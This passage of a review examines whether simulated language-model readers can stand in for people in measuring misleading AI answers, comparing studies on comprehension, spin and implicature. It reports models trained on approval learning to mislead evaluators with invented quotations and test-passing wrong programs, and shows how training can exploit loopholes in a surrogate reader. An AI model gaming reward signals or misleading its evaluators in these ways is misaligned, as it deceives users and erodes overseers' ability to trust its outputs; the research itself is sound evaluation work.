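| Correctness, after the imitation stage | 0.842 | 0.748 |
| Correctness, after full training | 0.850 | 0.739 |

People agreed with each other more than they agreed with Claude, and the gap was clearest for confidence. The figures for agreement between people are rough because they come from only 5 percent of the sample. Band and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.993 for the comparison model, but they had fixed its simulated confidence at 1 for every paragraph, and a correlation with a constant is undefined.

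The agreement with Claude would probably have been lower with ordinary readers. Of 117 workers who took a first test, 32 passed, and the 15 who did best on a second, hour-long test went on to the main task. Both tests used unambiguous examples. Band and colleagues later dropped five of the 15, along with their labels, because their agreement with Claude had fallen below 0.40. All five had perfect scores on the hour-long test, so they may well have become careless. But the same filter would remove an attentive reader who understood an ambiguous paragraph differently from Claude, and a reader quiz needs that reader's answers.

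The workers' task was also quite unlike a quiz. They could see the true answer, and they were told to ignore what they already knew and take the paragraph literally. They were reporting what the paragraph claimed, so the study couldn't show whether the paragraph had given them a false belief.

Band and colleagues argue that a small surrogate can do the reading because reading is "not a fundamentally hard task". In their example, a paragraph lists the possible answers with a percentage for each, and the reader only has to copy the numbers. But someone who reads response A and concludes that the supplement prevents colds has added a claim that isn't in the text, a mistake that a reader who takes everything literally would never make.

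In the experiment by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, the simulated listener overstated one side effect of training. It accepted 76 percent of right answers before training and only 55 percent afterwards, as if the model's answers had begun to sound too unsure. People accepted 84 percent before and 81 percent after. The two tests used different sets of questions, so the comparison is loose. This error was a false alarm, which is safer than missing a real problem, because only the human test could have caught a problem that the simulated listener missed.

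### Training against false beliefs and bad purchases

Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model on what its listener ended up believing, which is closer to a reader-quiz label. Their score, the belief misalignment measure described earlier, is how far each message moves the listener away from the facts on average. In one scenario, a seller describes a house that has a garage and a basement but is small, noisy and without a backyard. If the buyer is wrong about two of these five features at first and about four of them after four messages from the seller, the score is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. A seller who corrects the buyer gets a negative score.

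They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to play the seller and keep this score low. It averaged 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, a difference they describe as a 77.6 percent reduction in deception.

That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The raw score can be negative, but the published averages are on a scale from 0 to 1. If Abdulhai and colleagues converted the scores in the usual linear way, a score of 0.5 means the conversation left the buyer's beliefs as accurate as before. The standard model would then have been close to neutral, and the trained one would have corrected the buyer, which would be a good result.

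They also measured success with the score they had trained on, and a model still played the buyer. The correlation of 0.788 with human judgments, described earlier, comes from dialogues generated to compare existing models, so it doesn't show that people would find the trained seller more honest. Training for honesty may also have made the seller worse at its task, for which its average reward was 0.40, compared with 0.53 for the standard model.

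Liang and colleagues tested their shopping chatbots on people, and the timing of the simulated customer's opinions in training made a large difference. When the simulated customer, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its opinion before learning the outcome, the satisfaction it reported rose throughout training while the value of its purchases fell. Liang and colleagues score a purchase that fails the customer's requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Real shoppers who used the resulting chatbot averaged −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing, while those who used the chatbot trained on opinions given after the outcome averaged 0.43.

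Waiting for the outcome works because nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change it. For example, a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. The benefit also carried over to a general benchmark of made-up claims, where the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training only on shopping. Training on immediate opinions lowered it slightly, to 0.43.

In a reader quiz, the answer key serves as the outcome. The wording of response A can't change how many colds the participants had, but it can change what the simulated reader believes, and the score depends on both.

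### The inference that nobody tested

Abdulhai and colleagues describe a case much like the supplement reply. A seller truthfully mentions that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer, who needs many bedrooms, assumes it has those too. They left such connections between features out of their experiments because they thought human annotators would struggle to judge deception reliably. They also acknowledge that the score may miss manipulative framing and strategic ambiguity.

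They also warn that a speaker will look more deceptive than they are if the listener reads too much into a minor cue, and less deceptive if the listener distrusts everything. They consider their own results safe from this because their listener is rational. But a rational listener is a drawback for a developer who wants to know what ordinary users will believe. When half of all readers draw the same unwarranted conclusion, as in the supplement example, the quiz should count that against the response.

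In their reverse example, a seller falsely describes a small house with many bedrooms as big. The buyer cares most about the number of bedrooms and correctly infers that there are many. A score based only on that belief would reward the lie, so a developer who trains on quiz results still needs to check that individual sentences are true.

### Pleasing the simulated reader while misleading people

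Suppose a simulated reader is more careful than most people. The table adds a response D, a long answer that ends with "incidence did not differ between arms", a technical way of saying that colds were equally common in both groups. All the figures are invented.

| Response | People who believe "fewer colds" | Simulated readers who do |
|---|---|---|
| A, omits the number of colds | 55% | 15% |
| B, states it plainly | 12% | 10% |
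| D, states it in jargon at the end | 45% | 2% |

Training on the simulated answers would favour D, although it misleads almost four times as many people as B. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training makes whatever scores well more common. If the simulated reader were instead easier to mislead than people are, the model would learn to explain things that nobody would have misunderstood, which would waste readers' time but do less harm.

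Band and colleagues had to close a loophole of this kind in their surrogate. It estimated the probability of each possible answer separately, so the probabilities didn't have to add up to 1, and a paragraph could have scored well by making several answers look almost certain. They therefore subtracted five times the difference between the total and 1 from the score. If two answers have a probability of 0.9 each, the total is 1.8 and the penalty is 4 points, far more than a writer could gain by making both look likely.

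For loopholes that nobody has thought of, they used a standard penalty on drifting away from the original model. From the reward for each paragraph they subtracted

0.1 × ln(new probability / old probability),

where the two probabilities are the chances that the model would write that exact paragraph now and before this stage of training. Suppose a trick doubles the probability that the surrogate puts on the true answer. That adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the reward. The penalty cancels the gain once the paragraph has become 1,024 times as likely as before. This may sound like a lot, but a paragraph's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so ten words that are each twice as likely are enough.

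The penalty therefore discourages the model from developing a strange new style that works only on the surrogate. It does much less to prevent a misleading answer that the original model was already likely to write. If the original model tended to leave out the number of colds, the trained one can keep leaving it out without being penalized.

As a further check, Band and colleagues took the five versions of the model that the surrogate scored highest, had Claude read their paragraphs on 1,000 other questions, and kept the version with the best-calibrated forecasts. This can catch a version that scored well because of a mistake only the surrogate makes, but not one that scored well because of a mistake the surrogate learned from Claude.

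### Would a second model catch the mistake?

A developer could check one model's readings with a model from a different company. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 20 percent of the responses that mislead people. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4 percent. But if the second model misses 60 percent of the responses that the first missed, together they miss 12 percent.

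Language models are unlikely to be fully independent of each other, because they learn from much the same text and some learn from each other's output. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models acting as judges favored their own writing. They also found that a listener model did poorly at excluding its own knowledge from its judgments, especially when it was the same model as the speaker, so they hid the answers.

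The experiments also paired different models. With Mistral 7B as the listener, training improved the much larger Llama 3 70B from 53 to 80 percent on the comparison of right and wrong answers, a bigger gain than Mistral's own. Mistral was the listener in both training and testing, so the result shows that one model can learn to suit another, but a third model might have responded to the answers differently.

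Even very different judges can share a weakness. In the programming half of their study, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a task, because people who check programs tend to write a few simple tests of their own. The reward's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a human evaluator wrote, although training had never used those tests. People accepted 47.9 percent of the wrong programs, up from 29.6 percent before training.

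The reward agreed closely with people before training, but it still wasn't safe to train on because it shared their blind spot. Simulated readers could cause the opposite problem if several models all understand a phrase that most people don't. Adding more models would then make the developer more confident in the wrong score.

Only people can reveal that kind of mistake, and they have to read what the model writes after training, because its writing may have adapted to the simulated reader. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a fall in the average misbelief rate from 30 to 20 percent takes about 291 readers for the old model and 291 for the new one. Each reader of a given model can take a different prompt. If the simulated rate has fallen and the human rate hasn't, the developer should stop training on that simulated reader.

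### Is human approval any safer?

The obvious alternative is to go back to asking people which answers they approve of. Wen and colleagues' study is the best-known evidence that this can make answers more misleading, but its result for questions about long passages (described near the start) is now disputed.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but training cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage. The model being trained could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could earn a higher reward only by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training,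 the model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

They then used a newer model, gave both it and the reward model the full passages, and had the model reason before it answered. This time, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, but increased from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they removed the full passages, the model learned little, but its accuracy still didn't fall. The gain in accuracy therefore came mostly from the passages, while the newer model or the reasoning may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

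Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments, and they left out the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this study shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check a long source either. That is true of many raters, but their paper didn't mention that the passages were shortened, and a developer who noticed this would normally fix it. The 24-point rise in accepted wrong answers therefore doesn't reliably show what happens when a model has the information it needs.

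Wen and colleagues' study is still a useful warning about models that lack the information they need. Llama 2 often lacked the answers to Band and colleagues' trivia questions too, but it learned to express uncertainty because the logarithmic score penalized confident mistakes heavily. Wen and colleagues' model, also a version of Llama 2 7B, learned to support its guesses with invented quotations and statistics. The most important difference was probably that Band and colleagues trained their model against an answer key. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their model for correct answers instead of approval, it became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

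## Do simulated readers misunderstand the same things as people?

Simulated readers only partly misunderstand the same things as people. When a model gets a multiple-choice question wrong, it picks the wrong answer that students choose most often about half the time. Flattering wording in a medical abstract sways models more than experts, but the strongest models correctly read convoluted sentences that most people get wrong.

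A simulated reader can be wrong as often as people but choose each wrong answer at a different rate. Suppose that after reading response A, 55 of 100 people wrongly choose "fewer colds" and 5 wrongly choose "more". A model that chooses each of those answers in 30 of 100 runs is also wrong 60 times, but its estimate of the misbelief rate for "fewer" would be 30 percent instead of 55.

### As many mistakes, but not the same ones

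Liu and colleagues measured both in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* They collected 3,202 four-option questions, each answered by at least 50 students. On average, 60.5 percent of the students were right. Models of very different sizes then answered the same questions.

The probability a model gave each wrong option correlated only moderately with the share of students who chose it, at 0.28 to 0.37 for the larger models. At the highest correlation, the model's probabilities accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in students' choices. When a model answered wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random pick among three wrong options. Some of that advantage may come from obviously wrong options that neither students nor models choose.

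The last column below multiplies the two before it.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Questions it got wrong | Errors that matched the students' favourite | Questions on which it gave that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 56% | 52% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 39% | 51% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 (72) | 14% | 59% | 8% |

The Llama model was wrong almost exactly as often as the average student, but only half of its errors matched the students' most common wrong answer. When the largest Qwen model was wrong, it chose that answer more often than the other models did, but it was wrong so rarely that it did so on only 8 percent of questions. On average, at least 13 percent of students must have chosen the most common wrong answer, because at least a third of those who were wrong chose it.

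These figures also depend on the test format, in which models were given all four options and chose a letter. When Liu and colleagues instead measured how likely the model was to write each answer without being shown the alternatives, the match fell to 39 to 44 percent and the correlations to between 0.13 and 0.18. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in small models, using sentences such as "The movie is good", which can suggest that the movie is not excellent. The models drew such inferences far more often when they chose between two interpretations than when they judged one at a time. A simulated reader should therefore be shown all the options together, as people are.

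Only 285 of the 3,202 questions tested reading, and Liu and colleagues don't report results for them separately. Most of the others tested school subjects such as biology and mathematics, where students often go wrong because of a false belief they already held. In a reader quiz, the false belief may instead come from the text.

### Favourable wording sways models more than experts

Medical abstracts with spin are much closer to response A. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues used 30 cancer trial abstracts that described the treatment favourably even though the trials had found no statistically significant benefit on their main measure. Earlier researchers had written a neutral version of each abstract. In one pair, a breast cancer drug had not clearly delayed the disease longer than the comparison drug. The spun abstract called it "at least as effective" as the comparison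 drug, while the neutral one called it "not more effective" and added the death rates, which were similar in the two groups.

Yun and colleagues asked 22 models five questions about each abstract, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The questions covered the treatment's likely benefit, the rigour and importance of the study, and whether the full article or another trial would be interesting. Boutron and colleagues had asked clinicians and cancer researchers the same questions in 2014.

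Spin raised the experts' rating of the benefit by 0.71 points and the models' ratings by 3.38 points on average. All 22 models reacted more than the experts did. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of such studies, gives a wide 95 percent confidence interval for the experts' figure, from 0.07 to 1.35, but even the top of that range is less than half the models' average. The experts also rated the spun trials 0.59 points less rigorous, so the favourable wording may have made them a little suspicious.

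Models that could recognise spin were still influenced by it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, correctly sorted 97 percent of the abstracts into spun and neutral, but spin still raised its benefit ratings more than it raised the experts'. The same was true of the other models that sorted more than 80 percent correctly. A developer can't assume that a model that can explain why a text is misleading will apply that knowledge when it answers a quiz.

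The instructions made a large difference, however. When a model had to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the benefit, the average increase fell from 3.38 points to 1.14, which is within the experts' confidence interval. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit in one abstract on cervical screening 7 with spin and 3 without under the plain instructions, and 4 and 2 when it looked for spin first. A developer could adjust the instructions until the average effect equals the human one, but that wouldn't show that the model reacts most strongly to the abstracts that mislead people most, which ranking responses requires. The study doesn't test this, because it compares averages over the 30 pairs.

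The effect of spin also varies between models. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models summarise the abstracts in plain language, and three models then rated the summaries. Spin in the original abstract raised the benefit rating by 2.47 points when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the reader, 3.59 with GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model. The increase depended much more on which model read the summaries than on which wrote them. The same absolute limit on misleading answers would therefore be stricter for some simulated readers than for others.

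A second test used 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine, with neutral versions written by GPT-4o. No people rated these abstracts. The average increase was only 1.99 points, but GPT-4o may have left some of the spin in.

The 0.71-point figure is also a poor benchmark for a chatbot's users, most of whom are not cancer specialists. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories* studied lay readers. In each trial, 150 patients or caregivers read a news story with spin and another 150 read a version without it. They answered almost the same question about benefit as the specialists, on the same scale. Those who read the spun stories rated the treatments as more beneficial. If spin sways lay readers more than experts, the models' overreaction is smaller than it looks. To settle this, lay readers and models would have to rate the same abstracts.

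### Headlines and single words

Models and people reacted about equally, on average, to negative verbs in headlines. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) wrote several Chinese headlines for each of 30 real events and asked people and models to rate how misleading they were on a five-point scale. Replacing a neutral verb with a negative one raised the ratings by 0.76 points among 20 people and by an average of 0.74 points among four Chinese models, whose increases ranged from 0.33 to 1.06.

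The human figure has a margin of error of about 0.4 points in either direction, and nearly all the models fall within it. Zhou and Zhang rightly say that the sample is too small to show that people and models are equivalent. These ratings also don't show what anyone came to believe.

Their other question, about how serious the event was, is closer to measuring a belief. Emotional wording with an approximate number raised the models' ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and adding the article's text removed 54 to 80 percent of that effect. There are no human figures for this question, but the result suggests that organisers should give the simulated reader exactly what users will see, because a model that also has the source will look harder to mislead.

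Models' ratings sometimes shift in the same direction as people's, but by more. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people's ratings averaged 2.07 for sentences with "even" and 4.31 for sentences with "only". A model's ratings averaged 1.41 and 5.00, a gap 1.6 times as large. Part of the large effect of spin on the models' ratings could likewise come from the models using more of the scale. A quiz in which readers choose a factual answer avoids that problem.

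Models can also react to wording that makes no clear difference to people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gave each simulated participant the starting opinion of a real one and compared how their opinions then changed. Each topic's statement had two wordings. On one topic, real participants shifted by −0.43 under one wording and −0.36 under the other, while Claude Opus 4.6's simulated participants shifted by −0.50 and −0.13. The wording had no significant effect on people's shifts for any topic, but it affected three of the models on at least one. A simulated quiz could therefore rank one response above another because of similar differences in wording, even when people would see no difference.

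### True reports that suggest a false conclusion

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tried to mislead models without giving them a false statement. They took 1,090 rumours from six news events, such as the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, along with true reports about the same events from Twitter. The test had three steps:

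1. Three copies of GPT-4.1-mini built a series of short posts for each rumour. One selected true reports and wrote a story that made the rumour plausible, one split the story into posts and arranged them, and one checked the facts and asked for revisions until the posts were persuasive enough.
2. Another model read the posts without knowing the rumour and reported what it had concluded.
3. That model then saw the rumour and decided whether the posts supported it.

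In one case, the posts first mentioned that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was present early in the attack, and later that he had died. A model inferred that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. The supplement reply misleads readers in the same way.

Hu and colleagues tested 14 models, five times on each rumour. Twelve accepted more than 65 percent of the rumours. Commercial models accepted 74.4 percent on average, and models whose weights anyone can download accepted 70.3 percent. Asking two of the smaller models to reason step by step made them accept more rumours.

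These rates are not net misbelief rates, because no control group of models judged the rumours without the posts, and some models may have already believed them. The rumours also included unverified claims, some of which could be true. The experiment shows that true statements can mislead models, but it can't show whether models are easier to mislead than people, because no people read the posts.

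The posts were persuasive largely because they were revised repeatedly. Models accepted 77.0 percent of the Charlie Hebdo rumours after the full procedure, but only 26.8 percent when one model wrote the posts from a single prompt. An ordinary chatbot answer that omits something by chance is more like the single-prompt posts. But training a chatbot against a simulated reader also involves many rounds of adjustment. GPT-4.1-mini's posts also persuaded models from other companies.

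Using several models as readers didn't solve the problem. When at least three of five readers had to agree, the system still accepted 59.6 to 75.0 percent of the rumours, depending on the group of models. When another model reviewed the posts and all five reports, it accepted 57.7 to 69.5 percent. The five readers had all seen the same posts and often added the same missing link.

In a further test with 158 rumours and 80 true claims, Hu and colleagues tried a different change, which did help. They let four models answer "uncertain" and warned them when a story promoted a claim that no single post directly supported. The share of correct decisions rose by between 5.6 and 29.0 percentage points. We can't tell from this test how much of the gain came from the warning and how much from the extra option. Still, the result is a good reason to keep "don't know" in a simulated quiz, because a simulated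 reader that has to answer true or false may appear to hold a belief it would not otherwise report.

### Sentences that trip people but not the strongest models

After one quick read of "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods," most people say the man hunted the deer, although the sentence doesn't say what he hunted. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because its opening leads readers towards the wrong structure.

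*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on the same questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence. People averaged 28.3 percent correct. GPT-5 averaged 65.6 percent with little reasoning and 88.9 percent with more. The table gives an example and the average score for each of five kinds.

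| Example | Question (right answer) | People | GPT-5, less reasoning | GPT-5, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? (No) | 13% | 32% | 87% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? (No) | 42% | 65% | 94% |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? (Yes) | 28% | 83% | 82% |
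| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? (The teacher) | 32% | 98% | 98% |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? (No) | 37% | 100% | 99% |

People saw one word at a time, for less than half a second each, and had five seconds to answer. Running out of time counted as a mistake. A chatbot user can reread, so these error rates are surely higher than in ordinary use. But speed alone doesn't explain them. An earlier experiment with the same procedure, reported in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), also included simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" People got 95.4 percent of those right, compared with 37.0 percent of the questions about who hunted what.

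That experiment also showed that people go wrong by inferring what is plausible, even when the grammar doesn't lead them to it. Putting the clauses in a clearer order helped, but changing the deer to a child helped more, because a man is unlikely to hunt a child. Someone who concludes that a supplement prevents colds because it shortens them may be doing much the same thing. Most models showed the same pattern, though the models tested were less advanced than GPT-5, and the best of them averaged 78 percent.

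Taking the text away from the model before it answers is one way to make the conditions more equal. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) describes a simulated reader that reads a science article, forms a short memory of it, and answers without looking back. The researchers adjust it to match how often people answer correctly, answer wrongly, or say "I don't know", but they don't intend it to replace human testing.

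For a label, it matters whether the model scores differently on a confusing text than on a clear one. In the seven-structure study, Amouyal and colleagues paired each difficult sentence with a clearer one, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted." People did better on the clear versions. Very weak models did badly on both versions and very strong ones did well on both, so quiz scores from either would wrongly suggest that the two wordings were equally good.

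Yet larger models matched people more closely on which kinds of sentence were hardest. The best rank correlation was 0.93, for OpenAI's o4-mini, although this is a rough measure because there were only seven kinds of sentence. A model that rarely makes mistakes may therefore still help predict where people will make them, if the organisers look at its probabilities as well as its final answers.

The overlap between human and model mistakes also changes from one generation of models to the next. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) used questions with a hidden false assumption. The earliest and smallest models gave odd answers that people wouldn't give. A later version of GPT-3 missed the false assumption 72 percent of the time, as a hasty person might. A follow-up, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), reports that such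 human-like errors had disappeared in GPT-4. Its questions include the classic "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", which falsely assumes that Moses, rather than Noah, took the animals. A developer who checks a simulated reader against people therefore has to repeat the check after switching to a new model.

Models also don't necessarily go through a stage of making every kind of mistake that people make. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four models on three kinds of faulty sentence that people tend to accept, and none was consistently fooled the way people are.

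### What people hear between the lines

In a recorded conversation, someone says, "We're close to the golf course," and most listeners conclude that the speaker plays golf there. Linguists call this an implicature, something a speaker suggests without stating. Response A also contains one, because mentioning shorter colds in reply to a question about preventing them suggests that the answer is yes.

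For *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues collected 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up remark that cancels or weakens it. In the golf course example, the follow-up was "Unfortunately the house is taking up time." Five people rated how likely each conclusion was with the follow-up, and five rated it without. Models up to GPT-5.4 judged whether the same conclusions were true.

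| Type of conversation | Test | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for research | Draws the implied conclusion | 91% | 81% |
| Written for research | Draws it, then becomes less sure after the follow-up | 90% | 76% |
| Real | Draws the implied conclusion | 78% | 60% |
| Real | Draws it, then becomes less sure after the follow-up | 72% | 40% |

The second test closely matches the task of producing a reader-quiz label. To rank response B above response A, a simulated reader has to draw the false conclusion from A and drop it when B supplies the missing fact. In real conversations, the best model did both only 40 percent of the time.

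The scoring favoured people somewhat. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues compared each person's rating with that person's own average, then averaged the results across the five people, so someone who was cautious about everything could still pass. A model had to rate the conclusion as more likely true than false, which a cautious model would fail to do. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the models' tendency not to call something true when nobody has said it. In a quiz, though, that tendency would still keep a model from drawing the false conclusions that people draw.

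People and models agreed much more on sentences with "some", such as "Some places nail them for tax", which suggests that not all places do. But two models scored 100 percent on these without seeing the sentence, because they had learned that "not all" is usually a safe answer. Simulated readers therefore need a control group as much as human readers do.

*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) is more encouraging. Five models interpreted messages written by the researchers, and GPT-4o chose each interpretation about as often as a group of people did. Smaller models did worse. The two studies' results are compatible, because the models in the later study also did best on conversations written for research. A chatbot's answer to a real question may be more like the conversations on which those models did worse.

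### What each kind of difference does to a label

Models seem too easy to mislead in the spin study and too literal in the studies of difficult sentences and implicature. The age of the models may explain part of this difference, since the spin study used models from 2023 and 2024 and the implicature study included models up to GPT-5.4. The tasks may also matter, because an abstract's tone can raise a model's 0-to-10 rating of a treatment, while a model that answers yes or no can stick to what the text states. None of these studies showed people and current models the same answer with a crucial fact left out.

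The invented readers below show how each tendency would affect the supplement example.

| Reader | Believes "fewer colds" after A | After B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 12% | 43 points |
| Model that is too easily misled | 85% | 30% | 55 points |
| Model that is too literal | 3% | 2% | 1 point |
| Model that misreads B's wording | 20% | 40% | −20 points |

The easily misled model still ranks A below B, so its labels could be used to train a reward model. But it would fail as a check against a fixed limit. A developer who used it to reject every response that misled more than 20 percent of readers would reject B, which misleads only 12 percent of people.

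The literal model's results would lead us to approve both responses under the same rule, but they give almost no basis for ranking the two. By the earlier sample-size formula, telling 3 percent from 2 percent takes about 3,800 readings per response. Even that many readings would establish a one-point difference only for the model, and that difference may have nothing to do with people.

The model that misreads B ranks the two responses in the wrong order. But its average misbelief rate over both is 30 percent, close to the human average of 33.5 percent, so comparing only averages would make it look like the best of the three.

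Finding false alarms also takes far fewer human readings than finding missed problems. Suppose a simulated reader flags 100 of 1,000 responses as misleading, and checking a response takes 25 people. Checking the flagged responses takes 2,500 readings and will reveal most of the false alarms. Any misleading responses that the simulated reader missed are among the other 900, and checking all of those would take 22,500 readings.

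## Can a model imitate readers who know less or read carelessly?

Telling a strong model to answer like a weak student barely changes its answers. Models do better when they are given a detailed description of what a person can't do, or when they are asked to predict other people's mistakes instead of making them. Most of the evidence comes from school and medical exams, not from people reading AI answers.

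A model can take the supplement quiz as an ordinary reader would only if it sometimes skims and hasn't already learned what the trial found. But models process every word, and a model may have learned in training that a popular supplement doesn't prevent colds. It will then choose "about the same number" even after reading response A.

If a model answers correctly from memory in 80 percent of its runs and answers as people do in the rest, every misbelief rate falls to a fifth of the human rate. Quiz-takers who consult a chatbot lower the rates in the same way.

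| Reader (invented figures) | Control group | After A | After B | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 55% | 12% | 43 points |
| Model that answers from memory in 80% of runs | 6% | 11% | 2% | 9 points |
| Model that always answers from memory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The model in the middle row still ranks A below B, and extra simulated readings are cheap, but its scores can't be compared across topics. If an answer about an obscure supplement misled just as many people, it would score 55 percent instead of 11, because the model learned nothing about that supplement in training. Training on such scores would therefore do least to discourage misleading answers on the topics the model learned most about.

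A simulated control group can reveal whether a model's output reflects knowledge that many readers lack. If 30 percent of people choose "fewer" and the model almost never outputs it, that is probably the case.

### Asking a model to forget

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on questions from US medical licensing exams, Cambridge English reading tests, and the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The models answered once without a role and then as a weak, an average and a strong student. The role typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the Cambridge questions, GPT-5 got 95.8 percent right without a role, 95.7 percent as a weak student and 96.1 percent as a strong one.

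Many questions that are hard for people are easy for models. Among the third of medical questions that were hardest for students, 70 percent were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. On the other three tests, the figure was between 22 and 32 percent. Li and colleagues also had the models rate how hard each question was. The stronger models' ratings resembled each other more than they resembled the students' results.

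The role descriptions deliberately included little more than a student's level. Ignorance is also harder to imitate on an exam than on a quiz about a new trial. To fail an algebra question, a model has to suppress a skill, but it can't have learned about a trial published after its training. The exam results are therefore most relevant to quizzes about well-known facts.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, told simulated survey respondents that they had never heard of an obscure real product, such as a supplement, and had them rate it from 1 to 7. The same respondents rated an invented product with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. When asked directly, they never claimed to know a real product. Yet they rated real products with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones, and the gap for supplements was about the same.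 They rated household chemicals with documented dangers 0.57 points lower than their invented counterparts. Asking a model whether it knows something is therefore a weak test of whether that knowledge affects its other answers.

The models' ratings did leave out much of their knowledge. In another version of the test, respondents described as knowing little rated the real products with a good record at 3.89 on average, while an expert rated them at 5.51. The invented counterparts scored 3.37. Lee and colleagues did not compare these results with human ratings, and some of the gap between real and invented products may be because real names sound more convincing.

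A developer could use this trick and give the supplement in the quiz an invented name, so that the model couldn't draw on training data about the trial. But the model's answers might then also stop reflecting the popular belief that leads 30 percent of the control group to choose "fewer".

A model can also reveal information from its prompt that the person it is imitating wouldn't know. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models play characters in 480 short scenes. In one, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. Eleven fairly small open models revealed such information 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. Five of six commercial models rarely did. But when Zhang rearranged the prompt, the rate for one of those five, Gemini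 3.1 Pro, rose from 0 to 21 points. Leaving out everything the character couldn't perceive solved the problem. This is another reason to show a simulated reader only what users will see.

### Imitating a reader who skims

Removing text may also be the best way to imitate careless reading, though there is much less evidence about careless reading. If 40 percent of people stop before the end of a long answer, the organisers can delete its last lines in 40 percent of the runs, but they need human data to choose that figure.

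In the invented example from earlier, response D ended with "incidence did not differ between arms". Only 2 percent of simulated readers believed "fewer colds" after reading it, compared with 15 percent after response A. Without its ending, D is much like A, so deleting the ending in 40 percent of runs would raise D's rate to

0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 2% = 7.2%.

The rate among people was 45 percent. Even deleting the ending every time would give only 15 percent, because this model rarely draws the false conclusion from A either. The model therefore fails to imitate something besides skimming.

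*Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (2026) describes a system that uses a program, rather than a language model, to choose answers. Each simulated learner keeps a partial and sometimes distorted memory of the text, and the program scores the options using that memory, the learner's misconceptions and the difficulty of the question. This prevents the learner from suddenly knowing too much, but the system can only reproduce misconceptions that the program already contains.

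### Do weaker models make better weak students?

A model that knows less has less knowledge to suppress when it imitates a weaker student. The simulated students in *Take Out Your Calculators* poorly predicted which wrong answers real students choose, but they better predicted how many would be wrong. Each of ten open models played classes of students at four skill levels. For 631 maths questions, the researchers compared the share of each simulated class that answered correctly with national US results. The table shows the correlations for five of the models, with classes of 300. Each range covers grades 4, 8 and 12.

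| Model (billions of parameters) | Own accuracy | Correlation with real students' results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9) | 72% | 0.61 to 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 83% | above 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 81% | 0.42 to 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 (32) | 93% | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 93% | 0.58 to 0.62 |

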